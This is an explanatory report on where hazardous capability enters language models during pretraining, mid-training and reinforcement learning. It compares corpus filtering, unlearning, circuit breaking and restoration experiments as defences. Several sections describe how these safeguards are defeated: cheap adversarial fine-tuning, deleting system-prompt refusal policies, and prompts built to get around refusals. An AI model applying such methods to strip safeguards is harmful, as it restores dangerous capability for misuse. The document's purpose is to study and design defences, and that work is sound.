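# Shaping hazardous AI capability during mid-training and reinforcement learning

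## The training stages after pretraining and why they matter for safety

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one fragment at a time. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which developers set by training. The first and longest stage, pretraining, teaches the model to predict text from a very large general corpus. The shorter stages that follow are mid-training on selected material such as mathematics and code, supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and training makes rewarded attempts more likely. Some of the resulting capabilities are hazardous, meaning they could materially help someone cause severe harm, for instance by assisting weapons production or attacking computer systems.

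Much of a current model's skill at long reasoning and at multi-step work with tools comes from mid-training and RL. In models made up to about 2024, pretraining largely determined what a model could do, and the later stages mostly shaped how it behaved. Some of the capability that could make a model dangerous now develops weeks or days before release, sometimes on top of a base model that another company trained. This gives developers new points at which to intervene, though they may have less time to do it.

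### From corpus to release

The best documented recent case is Olmo 3, a model family that the non-profit Allen Institute for AI published with its data, code and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes each stage, and *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) gives the GPU-hours (hours of work by one training chip). The leading commercial models are much larger and their makers publish much less, so Olmo is a better guide to the order of the stages than to their scale.

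Training starts with choosing text. Ettinger and colleagues drew a mix of 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from a cleaned pool of 9 trillion, which came from web pages, academic PDFs, code repositories and similar sources. At this point a developer can still leave out any text, and the only drawback is that the model doesn't learn what that text would have taught it. Some developers filter for safety at this stage. xAI states in its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) that it classifies training data for quality and safety before training begins.

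Pretraining then runs the model through the corpus. At each position, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and training adjusts its parameters to make the actual next token more probable. This training signal does not distinguish true sentences from false ones, or harmless recipes from dangerous ones. Pretraining the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took about 44 days. A developer can stop the run or change the remaining data, but cannot easily remove a particular thing the model has already learned.

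Mid-training comes next, though the term has no standard definition, as Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2026) note in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*. They define it as an intermediate phase, shorter than pretraining and longer than fine-tuning, whose data are more specialised but still mixed with general text. The survey by Mo, Shi and colleagues (2025), *Mid-Training of Large Language Models*, also includes gradually reducing the learning rate (the size of each parameter change) and extending the model to long documents. Ettinger and colleagues treat long-document training as a separate stage, while *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) includes it in mid-training. By that last count, mid-training was 150 billion tokens for the smaller Olmo 3, under 3% of its pretraining, and 3.2 trillion for SmolLM3, or 40%. The broad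 sense is more useful for safety. In that sense, mid-training is a shorter stage after pretraining that continues on selected data, often mathematics, code, science and long documents.

Mid-training still uses next-token prediction but changes the training material, and the choice of material has specific effects. Liu and colleagues pretrained small models on web text, swapped in different specialised mixes partway, fine-tuned them all identically and measured prediction error. For their largest model, of one billion parameters, a mix with 20% code cut the error on Python from 2.174 to 1.888, while a mix with mathematics left it at 2.175. These models are tiny, and prediction error is only an indirect measure of capability, but the result suggests that the mid-training mix partly determines which skills the later stages can build on. The stage is also quick to repeat. Two parallel mid-training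 runs for the larger Olmo 3, with the merging and evaluation that followed, took about a day and a half. Morrison and colleagues found that 97.5% of the computing spent on mid-training and data mixing went to experiments before the final run.

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to predict a good response to a given request. Developers usually first teach it here to follow instructions, lay out its reasoning and decline certain requests. Olmo 3 then went through a brief round of preference tuning, which uses pairs of responses and trains the model to favour the better one, followed by RL. Developers can revise the examples, the pairs and the RL tasks until late in the process, and Olmo's developers ran these stages many times with different settings.

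| Stage (Olmo 3 Think, 32B) | What changes the model | Tokens | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The next token of general text | 5.5 trillion | 1,050,287 |
| Mid-training | The next token of selected text | 100 billion, run twice | 29,058 |
| Long documents | The next token of long texts | 100 billion | 23,497 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Example responses | about 22 billion, run twice | 18,070 |
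| Preference tuning | Better and worse responses in pairs | – | 661 |
| Reinforcement learning | Scores on the model's own attempts | about 18.7 billion | 95,900 |

Developers test checkpoints throughout training and test the finished model for hazardous capability before release. If they keep the model on their own servers, they can still add safeguards or withdraw it after release. They give up that control in an open-weight release, where they publish the parameters so that anyone can run and retrain the model.

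### How reinforcement learning changes a model

The kind of RL behind recent reasoning models uses rewards that a program can check. The task might be a mathematics problem with a known answer, or a piece of code that must pass a set of tests. The model makes several attempts at the same task, the program scores each one, and training raises the probability of the attempts that scored above the group's average while lowering the rest:

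Δθ ∝ Σᵢ Aᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ | x), where Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / s

Here x is the task, yᵢ is one attempt, and π(yᵢ | x) is the probability that the model, with its current parameters θ, gives to that attempt. The attempt's score is rᵢ, and r̄ and s are the average and standard deviation of the scores in the group. The term ∇ log π is the direction to move the parameters to make the attempt more likely. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes a recipe for a small Olmo 2 model that uses 16 attempts per task and penalizes drifting far from the starting model.

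Suppose four of the 16 attempts succeed and score 1, and the others score 0. The average is 0.25, so each success carries a weight of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all 16 fail or all 16 succeed, every score equals the average, so every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. This kind of RL therefore works on tasks that the model solves sometimes but not always. Morrison and colleagues describe discarding prompts that the model solved too often to learn from.

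The score also doesn't specify how the model should reach an answer. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its R1-Zero model by RL straight from a base model (the model before post-training), with no example answers. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains that the rewards covered only the correctness of the answer and the format of the response. The model still developed habits during training such as reflecting on a solution and trying another approach. This is a problem for safety because a developer who reads through the RL tasks learns what training rewarded, but much less about how the model came to succeed. However, DeepSeek's own account in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) credits much of the result to pretraining, which had exposed the base model to enough mathematics and code to produce plausible candidate solutions for RL to select from. Whether RL ever adds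 ability beyond that is disputed, and much of the safety argument depends on the answer.

Developers now use RL well beyond mathematics. They build RL environments, which are sets of tasks with tools and a way to score attempts, for software engineering, office work and research. Developers now shape what models learn in RL mainly through the tasks they supply. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a post-training recipe with no new algorithm, in which the substantive changes were in the automated pipelines that generate tasks and environments. For the preceding model, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek trained a separate expert model for each domain, such as mathematics or coding, and then trained a single model to imitate them all.

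The stages may not stay this distinct. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, show that RL with pass-or-fail rewards can take the same mathematical form as pretraining, with the model's own successful attempts as the text to predict. They mix general text, curated text and RL attempts in a single run, and get better results than from separate stages with the same amount of computing. Their controlled experiment used a model of only 124 million parameters, but if large developers adopt the approach, there would be no clear point at which to apply a safety rule meant for "before RL begins".

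### How much has moved into the later stages

In December 2024, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) stated that post-training took 5,000 of the 2.788 million GPU-hours used in training, or about 0.2%. That figure presumably excludes the compute used for the R1 models, from which V3 acquired some of its reasoning ability. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), published a month later, reported that pretraining accounted for 90–95% of the arithmetic operations used to train the base models. In July 2025, xAI announced in *Grok 4* (2025) that it had run RL "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, using over ten times as much compute as before.

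Olmo 3 falls in between. RL took about 8% of the GPU-hours in the final training of the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. Across the whole project, including failed runs and experiments, Morrison and colleagues put RL at 17%, and by their figures everything after pretraining came to slightly more than half. Most of the RL compute went to generating the model's attempts, which averaged over 10,000 tokens each.

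The highest reported shares of compute spent on post-training come from Cursor, which makes a code editor and trains its own coding models on other developers' base models. Digital Applied, an agency relaying Cursor's launch of Composer 1.5 in early 2026, reported that post-training had used more compute than the base model's pretraining. For Composer 2.5, in May 2026, Handy AI's *Model Drop* reported that 85% of the compute budget went to Cursor's own RL and post-training. Both reports are second-hand, and one would expect an extreme proportion for a specialised coding product. Cursor does state directly that Composer 2 and 2.5 start from the same checkpoint, Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, so the improvement between them comes entirely from later training.

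OpenAI may have done something similar for longer. Kourabi and Patel (2026), outside analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis, claim that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used the base model of GPT-4o. Their claim is consistent with *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026), in which Scale AI, a supplier of training data to several large developers, says its work is now mostly for RL.

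Compute is only a proxy for skill, which benchmark scores from two generations of Olmo measure more directly. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 2 and Olmo 3 have similar designs and similar amounts of pretraining, 6.06 and 5.5 trillion tokens. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the base model's score rose from 31.0 to 43.8 between the generations, and some of that gain came from mid-training. The finished model's score rose from 49.2 to 96.2. On the AIME 2025 mathematics contest, the finished models scored 0.9 and 78.1. Only the newer model writes out long reasoning before it answers, so part of the gap reflects extra work at answering time, but the later training stages taught the model to make use of that work. RL alone accounts for a smaller part of the improvement. Morrison and colleagues credit it with gains over the preference-tuned model of 5 to 6 points on complex reasoning and 8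 to 13 on following instructions.

Pretraining still matters. DeepSeek went from 14.8 trillion pretraining tokens in 2024 to 45 trillion in September 2026. Rush notes in *A technical report on Composer 2* that a lower pretraining loss, meaning better prediction of text, led to better results from RL afterwards.

The split between pretraining and RL compute is mostly unknown for the leading closed models. xAI's model card for Grok 4 covers training in one paragraph, which names the techniques but gives no sizes. Where figures do exist, they are hard to compare. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts RL compute as the sum of generating attempts, scoring them against a reference copy of the model and updating the parameters, and other accounts may count less. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, assumes that RL gets 5–20% of a chip's peak speed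 and pretraining 15–35%, so the same RL run can look considerably larger in GPU-hours than in operations. Epoch also calls the public data on RL scaling thin. The direction since 2024 is clear enough, but any precise RL share quoted for a frontier model is probably a guess.

### Knowledge, skill and willingness

"Dangerous capability" covers three things that training affects in different ways. Hazardous knowledge is information, such as facts about pathogens or software flaws. Hazardous skill is the ability to complete a harmful task, which includes planning, using tools, and noticing and recovering from errors. Willingness is whether the model will help when someone asks.

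xAI's evaluations of Grok 4 from August 2025 happen to measure the three more or less separately. On a test of practical virology knowledge the model scored 60–71%, depending on the version, against 22.1% for human experts. On 40 security challenges that it had to solve as an agent, it succeeded in 43%. (Models have moved on a long way since.) Its willingness looked close to nil: it answered essentially none of the harmful requests it should have refused, and at most 1% when the testers added prompts meant to get around refusals. On a benchmark of harmful multi-step tasks, however, it complied 14% of the time. The tests differ, so the comparison is loose, but refusals learned in conversation may not fully carry over to agentic work.

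xAI removed its safeguards before measuring knowledge and skill. It had to, because a refusal shows nothing about what a model could do. For the same reason a near-zero compliance rate leaves the knowledge and skill where they were, within reach of anyone who can undo the refusals, for example by adversarial fine-tuning (further training to restore a suppressed capability). Part of Grok 4's willingness was never in the parameters to begin with. xAI put its refusal policy in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation, and someone running an open-weight model can delete those.

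Knowledge comes mainly from pretraining and mid-training, so choices about training text affect it most directly. Skill draws on that knowledge but depends heavily on practice, which RL supplies. Supervised fine-tuning and RL from human or automated ratings shape willingness. This division is approximate, since mid-training data now include worked reasoning, which is closer to skill than to fact, and an RL environment with web search can expose the model to new facts. Still, a safeguard aimed at knowledge, skill or willingness can easily miss the other two. A model with a carefully filtered corpus could become a very good general hacker by practicing ordinary software tasks, and a model with no agentic training could still recite hazardous information that should have been kept out of its corpus.

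### Lead time, and where people disagree

A safeguard's lead time is how far in advance work on it must begin. For Olmo 3, about 56 days passed between the start of pretraining and the evaluation of the first 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, and the final RL runs took about five of those days. If the safeguard has to be in force by the end of the 56 days, a corpus filter must be finished eight weeks earlier, when pretraining starts, and the time needed to build it adds to the lead time. A rule about which RL tasks to exclude can wait until the last week. A classifier safeguard, a separate system that screens a deployed model's traffic and blocks harmful exchanges, only has to be ready on the day of release.

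Reusing a base model makes the first of these much longer. If Kourabi and Patel are right, any filter on the corpus behind GPT-5, released in August 2025, had to be in place before GPT-4o came out in May 2024. Cursor could not filter the corpus because Moonshot had already chosen it. Developers can plan some safeguards closer to release if they apply them late in training, but they also have less time to respond to hazards that emerge then. If a hazardous skill first appears in the final week of RL, the developer has very little time to test the model and decide what to do, unless it is prepared to hold the release.

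Some would keep hazardous material out of the pretraining corpus, because every later stage builds on the base model and knowledge left out from the start is the hardest for anyone to restore. Others would control hazardous capability during mid-training and RL, because dangerous skill depends on data and tasks that developers choose late, when they already have a working model to test. A third group would put most of the effort into protecting the finished model with classifier safeguards, access limits and monitoring. They think hazardous capability is too often dual-use (as valuable to a vaccine researcher or a security engineer as to an attacker) for anyone to train it away without losing too much legitimate use. A developer can do all of these at once, and xAI does some of each. The disagreement is over which measures would still protect against misuse if the others failed, and which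 to prioritize over the next year.

Much of that argument depends on what RL does. If RL only elicits capabilities acquired in pretraining, then leaving certain tasks out of RL hides a capability that someone else can elicit later, and the place to intervene is the pretraining corpus. If RL adds new capabilities, removing hazardous material from the corpus guarantees little. Two practical questions are whether a developer can withhold a hazardous skill while training related useful ones, and whether hazardous skills can emerge from late training that nobody considered hazardous. People also disagree about how much time the later stages leave to act, and about whether current tests and rules would catch a capability that appeared after pretraining.

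## The case for deciding before pretraining begins

The case for acting on the pretraining corpus rests on the claim that later training changes what a model does with its knowledge far more easily than it erases that knowledge. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, reports an argument that safety fine-tuning often acts as a "wrapper" around capabilities that remain. Anyone who can retrain the model can remove this wrapper.

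Unlearning is meant to remove particular knowledge from a trained model, but so far the removal has mostly been easy to reverse. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) reviewed earlier attempts to make unlearning last and found that several hundred steps of adversarial fine-tuning, or fewer, consistently undid it. A step is one update of the model's parameters, and at the speed of their own experiments, a few hundred steps take well under an hour on two chips.

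The other reason to decide before pretraining is that later stages build on what the base model already has. DeepSeek credited much of R1's success to its base model. RL can't improve a model on tasks it never solves, so a base model trained on nothing about a hazardous subject would produce few successes for RL to reinforce. The same gap would slow down anyone who retrains an open-weight model, which its developer can't withdraw after release.

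### Filtering a corpus, step by step

By the end of 2025, several large developers had said that they filtered pretraining data for safety, but none had explained what they removed, how much, or what difference it made. Measuring that difference requires training the same model from scratch more than once, with and without the material. O'Brien and colleagues, from the open research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, did this with models of 6.9 billion parameters.

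O'Brien and colleagues targeted the material behind WMDP-Bio instead of working with real weapons information. WMDP-Bio is a public multiple-choice test of about 1,270 questions on biology that is harmless in itself but close to what a biological weapons effort would draw on. The test's makers also supply 24,453 scientific papers that cover this material and 66,360 on general biology. O'Brien and colleagues used both collections to build a two-part filter.

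The first step was to build a blocklist. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, read 15,231 of the target papers, picked out technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary text, and then checked that each term was relevant on its own. The researchers kept a term only if target papers accounted for at least 40% of its appearances in the biology collections, which left 6,178 terms. Any document with two or more of them was flagged. More than 90% of documents passed at this stage, which took almost no compute because matching strings needs no AI model. On labelled test documents, the blocklist caught 98% of the target material, but 42–56% of what it flagged was harmless, depending on the test set.

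The researchers used the classifier to keep some of those harmless documents. They fine-tuned ModernBERT-Large, a small language model, on 198,184 labelled documents to separate target material from everything else. They ran it only on documents the blocklist had flagged and set its cut-off very low, at 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a flagged document was kept only if the classifier found almost no sign of target material in any part of it.

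Pretraining then used 500 billion tokens of web text, from about 410 million documents. Mid-training, which O'Brien and colleagues call annealing, used another 50 billion tokens. Half of this mix was fresh web text, about 30% was academic writing (mostly research papers) and the rest was instructions and question-and-answer pages. The team included more science than a standard mix would have, so that the unfiltered model would do well on WMDP-Bio and the filter would have something to remove. All the models were trained on 550 billion tokens and were otherwise identical.

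For every filtered model, the researchers filtered both the pretraining and mid-training data, varying only the strictness. The blocklist alone removed 8.42% of pretraining documents and 9.36% of mid-training documents. When the classifier reviewed the flagged mid-training documents, the share removed fell to 4.96%.

| Pretraining filter | Mid-training filter | WMDP-Bio, multiple choice (%) | WMDP-Bio, options hidden (%) | MMLU, general knowledge (%) |
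|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 |
| Blocklist | Blocklist and classifier | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist | 36.8 | 25.2 | 43.2 |

Random guessing scores 25% on both versions of WMDP-Bio. The multiple-choice version leaves out 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. On the full test, always picking the longest answer scores 46%. In the version with hidden options, the researchers don't show the model the options and instead take the one it gives the highest probability as its answer. The filtered models score at about chance on this version, which is the best evidence that they lack the knowledge being tested. On multiple choice, filtering removes only about half of the models' lead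 over guessing, possibly because a model with some general biology can still rule out bad options.

Filtering did little damage elsewhere. Averaged over four general benchmarks, the filtered models scored between half a point lower and nearly two points higher than the unfiltered one. Filtering added 0.83% to the training compute when the data for both stages went through both parts of the filter, and 0.61% when the pretraining data went through the blocklist alone. The filtering run took a day and a half on 80 chips. These figures leave out the labelled papers that the filter depends on. WMDP puts the cost of its datasets and tests, which cover more than biology, at over $200,000. A developer who wanted to filter for a less well-studied hazard would have to pay for something similar first.

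None of these comparisons isolates mid-training, because the results include no model that combines a filtered pretraining corpus with an unfiltered mid-training mix, or the reverse. In the rows that differ only in their mid-training filter, adding the classifier to that filter lowered the multiple-choice score by about 1.5 points and raised the hidden-options score by 0.6 or 2.3 points, depending on the pretraining filter. Differences that small, in opposite directions, are weak evidence about filter strictness and no evidence about what an unfiltered mix would do. EleutherAI published checkpoints from the end of filtered pretraining, so anyone with the compute to train on 50 billion tokens could run the missing test.

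In one other mid-training intervention, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the target papers with false facts, then mixed the results into the data. They hoped a model with wrong beliefs would be harder to correct than an ignorant one, but the false papers gave no convincing benefit over filtering and often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that even false biology made the models better at recognising a plausible answer.

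Anthropic published a similar experiment in August 2025, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained pairs of models from scratch. The score on hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing scores 25%, so the model started only 8.7 percentage points above chance, and the reported 33% reduction is a loss of 2.9 of those points. General knowledge, code, prose and natural science showed no significant loss.

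In their comparison of classifiers, a prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best at sorting synthetic test documents, but adding it as a second check on the chosen classifier produced a filter that slightly raised the hazardous score. Real web pages apparently differ enough from synthetic documents that a developer can't judge a filter without training a model on its output.

### Retraining the filtered models

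Post-training safeguards can also produce low scores on a finished model, so low scores alone would not distinguish filtering from them. O'Brien and colleagues compared their filters with circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal activity whenever it processes hazardous text. Before any tampering, the two methods performed about equally well.

Filtering held up better than circuit breaking under adversarial fine-tuning, in which the researchers trained each model on the target papers for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The circuit-breaking model returned to the unfiltered model's level after a small fraction of this training. The filtered models also improved but were still noticeably below that level at the end, which is why the researchers claim an advantage of more than an order of magnitude. Circuit breaking also failed when they fine-tuned on ordinary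 Wikipedia text with no hazardous content, while the filtered models' scores didn't change. So a company that fine-tunes a model on its own documents could disable a post-training safeguard without meaning to, but would probably not undo the effect of filtering.

In a companion article, *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI describes this as resistance rather than robustness, because it does not expect filtering to survive unlimited fine-tuning on good data. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one fine-tuning run of that length costs about $50 in computing, assuming the attacker already has suitable data and knows how to train a model. O'Brien and colleagues think the data may be the real obstacle, since they needed experts to assemble the papers they used. That seems reasonable for obscure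 hazards but less so for subjects with a large open literature.

Maiwald and colleagues also ran their own test on models trained on protein sequences instead of text. They left viral proteins out of pretraining for models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Filtering reduced performance on viral proteins more in larger models, and barely changed performance on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences then recovered the lost performance for at most about $80, even in the largest model.

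### Finer filters and active suppression

A document filter must keep or discard a whole document, though the hazardous passage may be two sentences in an otherwise useful article. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a stand-in for a hazardous subject and tried to preserve the model's capability in biology, which is closely related. One version left the medical tokens in the model's input but did not train the model to predict them. A stricter version replaced them with a placeholder.

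They measured the effect as a loss of compute efficiency, meaning the fraction of a filtered model's training compute that an unfiltered model would need to predict medical writing equally well. For their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, this fraction was one seven-thousandth with token removal and about one thirtieth with document filtering. The loss grew with model size under both methods. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams. Filtering slightly reduced performance in biology and did not reduce it in more distant subjects.

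The 7,000-fold figure describes how far behind the model is when training ends. Catching up by fine-tuning on medical text takes much less training than that figure suggests. Rathi and Radford compared filtering with RMU, a widely used unlearning method, by counting the tokens each model needed to match the unfiltered model on medical text. They summarise the advantage of filtering as up to tenfold. Token removal needed 13 times as many tokens as RMU, the milder token method 3 times as many, and document filtering only 1.5 times as many.

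That last number appears to conflict with the order of magnitude reported in *Deep Ignorance*, which also filtered whole documents. The experiments don't strictly contradict each other, because they differ in subject, model size, unlearning method and measure (exam answers in one, text prediction in the other). But the claim that filtering beats unlearning is better supported than any particular multiple.

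In *DETER* (November 2026), Glarou and Jaggi went further by training against the unwanted subject during pretraining. They removed the documents with the most medical content, up to 20% of the corpus by tokens. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on a portion of the removed text to make it less probable. The ordinary steps repaired any damage to the model's knowledge of other subjects.

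With suppression, a model of about one billion parameters needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to match an unfiltered model's predictions, just over 20 times the 0.10 million needed after document filtering alone. The figure was 0.23 million with token filtering and 0.15 million after applying RMU to the filtered model. The advantage of suppression grew with model size, from threefold at 113 million parameters. Performance on biology fell somewhat more than under filtering alone, and performance on general text hardly fell.

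These amounts are still small. Glarou and Jaggi report that 2.09 million tokens is 0.010% of the model's pretraining tokens, and that fine-tuning undid every method they tried. Undoing document filtering took 0.13 million tokens for their smallest model and 0.10 million for their largest, so its protection did not grow with size. Filtering may leave bigger models further behind at first without making them harder to retrain. In the protein models, recovery did get harder with size, so it is unclear whether protection grows with model size.

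### Where the case is weakest

Every language model of published size in these experiments has fewer than seven billion parameters, and most have fewer than two billion. The unfiltered model in *Deep Ignorance* scored 53% on the full WMDP-Bio test, while Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size with far more training, scored 72%. A more capable model might work out missing facts from general science, or learn a subject from the few documents the filter misses. Rathi and Radford themselves suggest that filtering could become more effective with scale up to a point and then less effective.

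The tests also mostly measure knowledge. The closest to a large-scale test of skill comes from Moonshot. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported the company's October 2026 announcement that it had reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model in the three-trillion-parameter class. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), which relays Reuters, Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from both the training corpus and the RL environments. On its in-house test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81%, against 90.5% for a version without these measures, and still beat its predecessor. Moonshot changed two stages at once, so we can't tell which change mattered. The result suggests that a model trained to program well will keep most of its hacking skill after the obvious hacking material is removed.

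Filtering also doesn't prevent a model from using information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of target papers and tested the models with and without the abstract in view. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model with it. Circuit breaking stopped the models from using the supplied text, but no combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. The researchers reply that someone who can find the right paper can read it without a model's help. That is a fair answer for a chatbot that summarises a page, but a weaker one for an agent that can search for many papers, combine them and plan the work, and such agents are now ordinary products.

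Filtering also does little to reduce a model's willingness to comply with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues examined models from another group, which had filtered out toxic and generally harmful text. These models were only slightly harder to fine-tune into compliance than unfiltered ones, and were easier to sway with a series of examples in the prompt. Their explanation is that willingness doesn't depend on any particular fact, so a model can learn it from almost any part of the training data, while precise facts come from a small number of documents.

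Models that lack hazardous knowledge may also be worse at refusing the right questions. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) continued pretraining existing models on hazardous biology, with a special marker before the hazardous sentences. They then trained the models to answer hazardous questions when the marker was present and refuse when it was absent. The provider never supplies the marker to users. For a 14-billion-parameter model, accuracy on WMDP-Bio fell from 79.2% to 17.9%, while the average on general and biology tests fell only from 79.7% to 74.2%. The same refusal training without the hazardous answers cut that average to 47.9%, because the model began refusing harmless questions too. Across 24 runs, models that retained more hazardous knowledge were better at refusing only what they should.

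Rathi and Radford found almost the reverse. After refusal training, their token-removal model declined medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals elsewhere. The most likely explanation is that the models in the two studies had to make different distinctions. A model can easily separate medicine from everything else when all medical text is unfamiliar to it. Lee and colleagues' model had to distinguish between virology questions that share most of their vocabulary, and Rathi and Radford's filtered models had trouble telling one branch of medicine from another. Filtering may therefore make it harder for a developer to serve vaccine researchers while refusing attackers. But the marker method works only if the parameters stay on the provider's servers, so it doesn't help with an open-weight release, where the case for filtering is strongest.

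The last difficulty is that a clean pretraining corpus protects a model only as long as every later dataset is clean too, and mid-training mixes contain many of the scientific papers that a filter would target. In *Deep Ignorance*, the blocklist and classifier together removed 4.96% of the mid-training documents. If those were of average length, they held about 2.5 billion tokens, eight times as many as the entire fine-tuning attack used. Many of the documents were surely harmless, because the cut-off was low. But if only one token in eight was relevant, an unfiltered mix would have given the model as much relevant text as the attack did.

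None of these studies included that experiment, so how much knowledge would return is unknown. Regardless of the exact amount, a developer that filters its pretraining corpus has to apply the same filter to the mid-training mix, and a company that builds on someone else's filtered base model can accidentally restore the missing knowledge.

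## The case for using mid-training and reinforcement learning as control points

If a company can accidentally restore missing knowledge during mid-training, it can also use that stage to choose what its model learns. No single text makes the case for doing this, so one has to piece it together from a few proposals, some experiments and what developers already do. The central claim is that decisions made during mid-training and RL are cheaper, better informed and easier to reverse than the choice of a pretraining corpus.

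Correcting a training decision takes less compute when the decision was made at a later stage. To change the pretraining corpus of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, a developer would have to repeat pretraining, which took about 1.05 million GPU-hours. Changing the mid-training mix would mean repeating that stage and everything after it, which took about 167,000 GPU-hours, and changing the RL tasks would mean repeating about 96,000. This advantage shrinks as the later stages grow. For a model like Cursor's Composer 2.5, redoing them would mean repeating most of the training.

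The developer also knows more by mid-training. When filtering the pretraining corpus, it had to guess which subjects would matter in a model that didn't exist yet. Now it has a working base model to test, and trial runs are short enough to compare several data mixes. These trials matter because Anthropic found that tests on sample documents don't reliably show how well a filter will work. If a trial goes badly, a developer that saved a checkpoint before mid-training can go back and run the stage differently.

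The obvious weakness is that a late decision governs only what the model learns late. How much this matters depends on the safeguard.

### Filtering the mid-training mix

A developer can filter the mid-training mix with the same tools as a pretraining corpus, over far fewer documents. For the most thorough filter that O'Brien and colleagues built, classifying the mid-training documents took 3% of the total compute, compared with 26% for the pretraining documents. Almost all the rest went on labelling and generating examples to train the classifier. Once a filter exists, running it on a new mix takes very little extra compute.

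The developer can also adjust how strict the filter is. O'Brien and colleagues chose a cut-off that removed 4.96% of the mid-training documents, while a much looser one removed 2.02%. They replaced the removed documents with ones that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had passed, to avoid losing general science along with the target papers.

A filter of this kind mainly limits knowledge, and starting it late makes it much weaker. Rathi and Radford trained models of up to 521 million parameters and began filtering medical tokens at different points in pretraining. Starting 40% of the way through made the filter about ten times less effective, again measured in training compute, and filtering only towards the end was far worse. Liu and colleagues cite published models in which mid-training took between 2% and 20% of total training, so a filter that starts there misses at least the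 first 80%.

Filtering only the mid-training mix will therefore do little about knowledge that is common on the web. It should do more about specialised material that a developer adds in bulk at this stage. Microsoft AI (2026), for example, reports that mid-training for its MAI-Thinking-1 model put more weight on science, mathematics and code to prepare for RL. O'Brien and colleagues did not test filtering at this stage alone, so we can only guess at the size of the effect. If the developer publishes the weights, the model will still lack anything it never learned until someone trains it on that material.

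### Putting filtered content back

Rathi and Radford draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same experiment. They argue that because most of the benefit of filtering comes early, a developer could filter the corpus and later train the dual-use content back in at moderate cost. The developer could then release the filtered model to the public and give vetted users the full version.

The argument has a gap because the experiments varied when filtering began but never put the removed text back. The result could even count against the argument, since late restoration should be harder if a model learns more from text it sees early.

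Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, because they tested restoration directly. They trained an 800-million-parameter model on general text, papers and code. They then fine-tuned copies of it, each on a single subject: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, or the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Each subject had about 40 million tokens, compared with 16 billion in the general corpus. They mixed general text into the fine-tuning so that the copies wouldn't lose other abilities. For comparison, they trained models from scratch with one subject included in the data.

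The copies nearly matched the models trained from scratch, both on the restored subject and on everything else. Producing the general model and a copy for each of the four subjects this way took as much training compute as a single ordinary run, whereas training all five separately took five times as much. Training only a low-rank adapter, a small add-on to the base model, worked about as well and performed comparably to filtering in models of up to five billion parameters.

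Liu and colleagues give some reason for caution, because they found that a heavier mix of code generally couldn't make up for introducing it late. They trained models of 70 and 160 million parameters on 128 billion tokens, introducing code at different points in the run. A mix with 80% code worked best when the code came early, but did substantially worse than a 10% mix when it came after 105 billion tokens. The two sets of results may differ because programming is a broad skill, while Roland and colleagues restored small, specialised bodies of text. If so, a developer could restore the literature on a few viruses late in training more easily than the whole of biology.

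In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, the blocklist removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. If those were of average length, they held about 42 billion tokens, and restoring what was filtered out with one pass over them would take roughly 8% of the pretraining compute. The developer already has these documents and has sorted them, while an attacker would have to collect them first. This is probably the main reason restoration would take modest resources for the developer and much more for anyone else.

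### A general model and a restricted biology model

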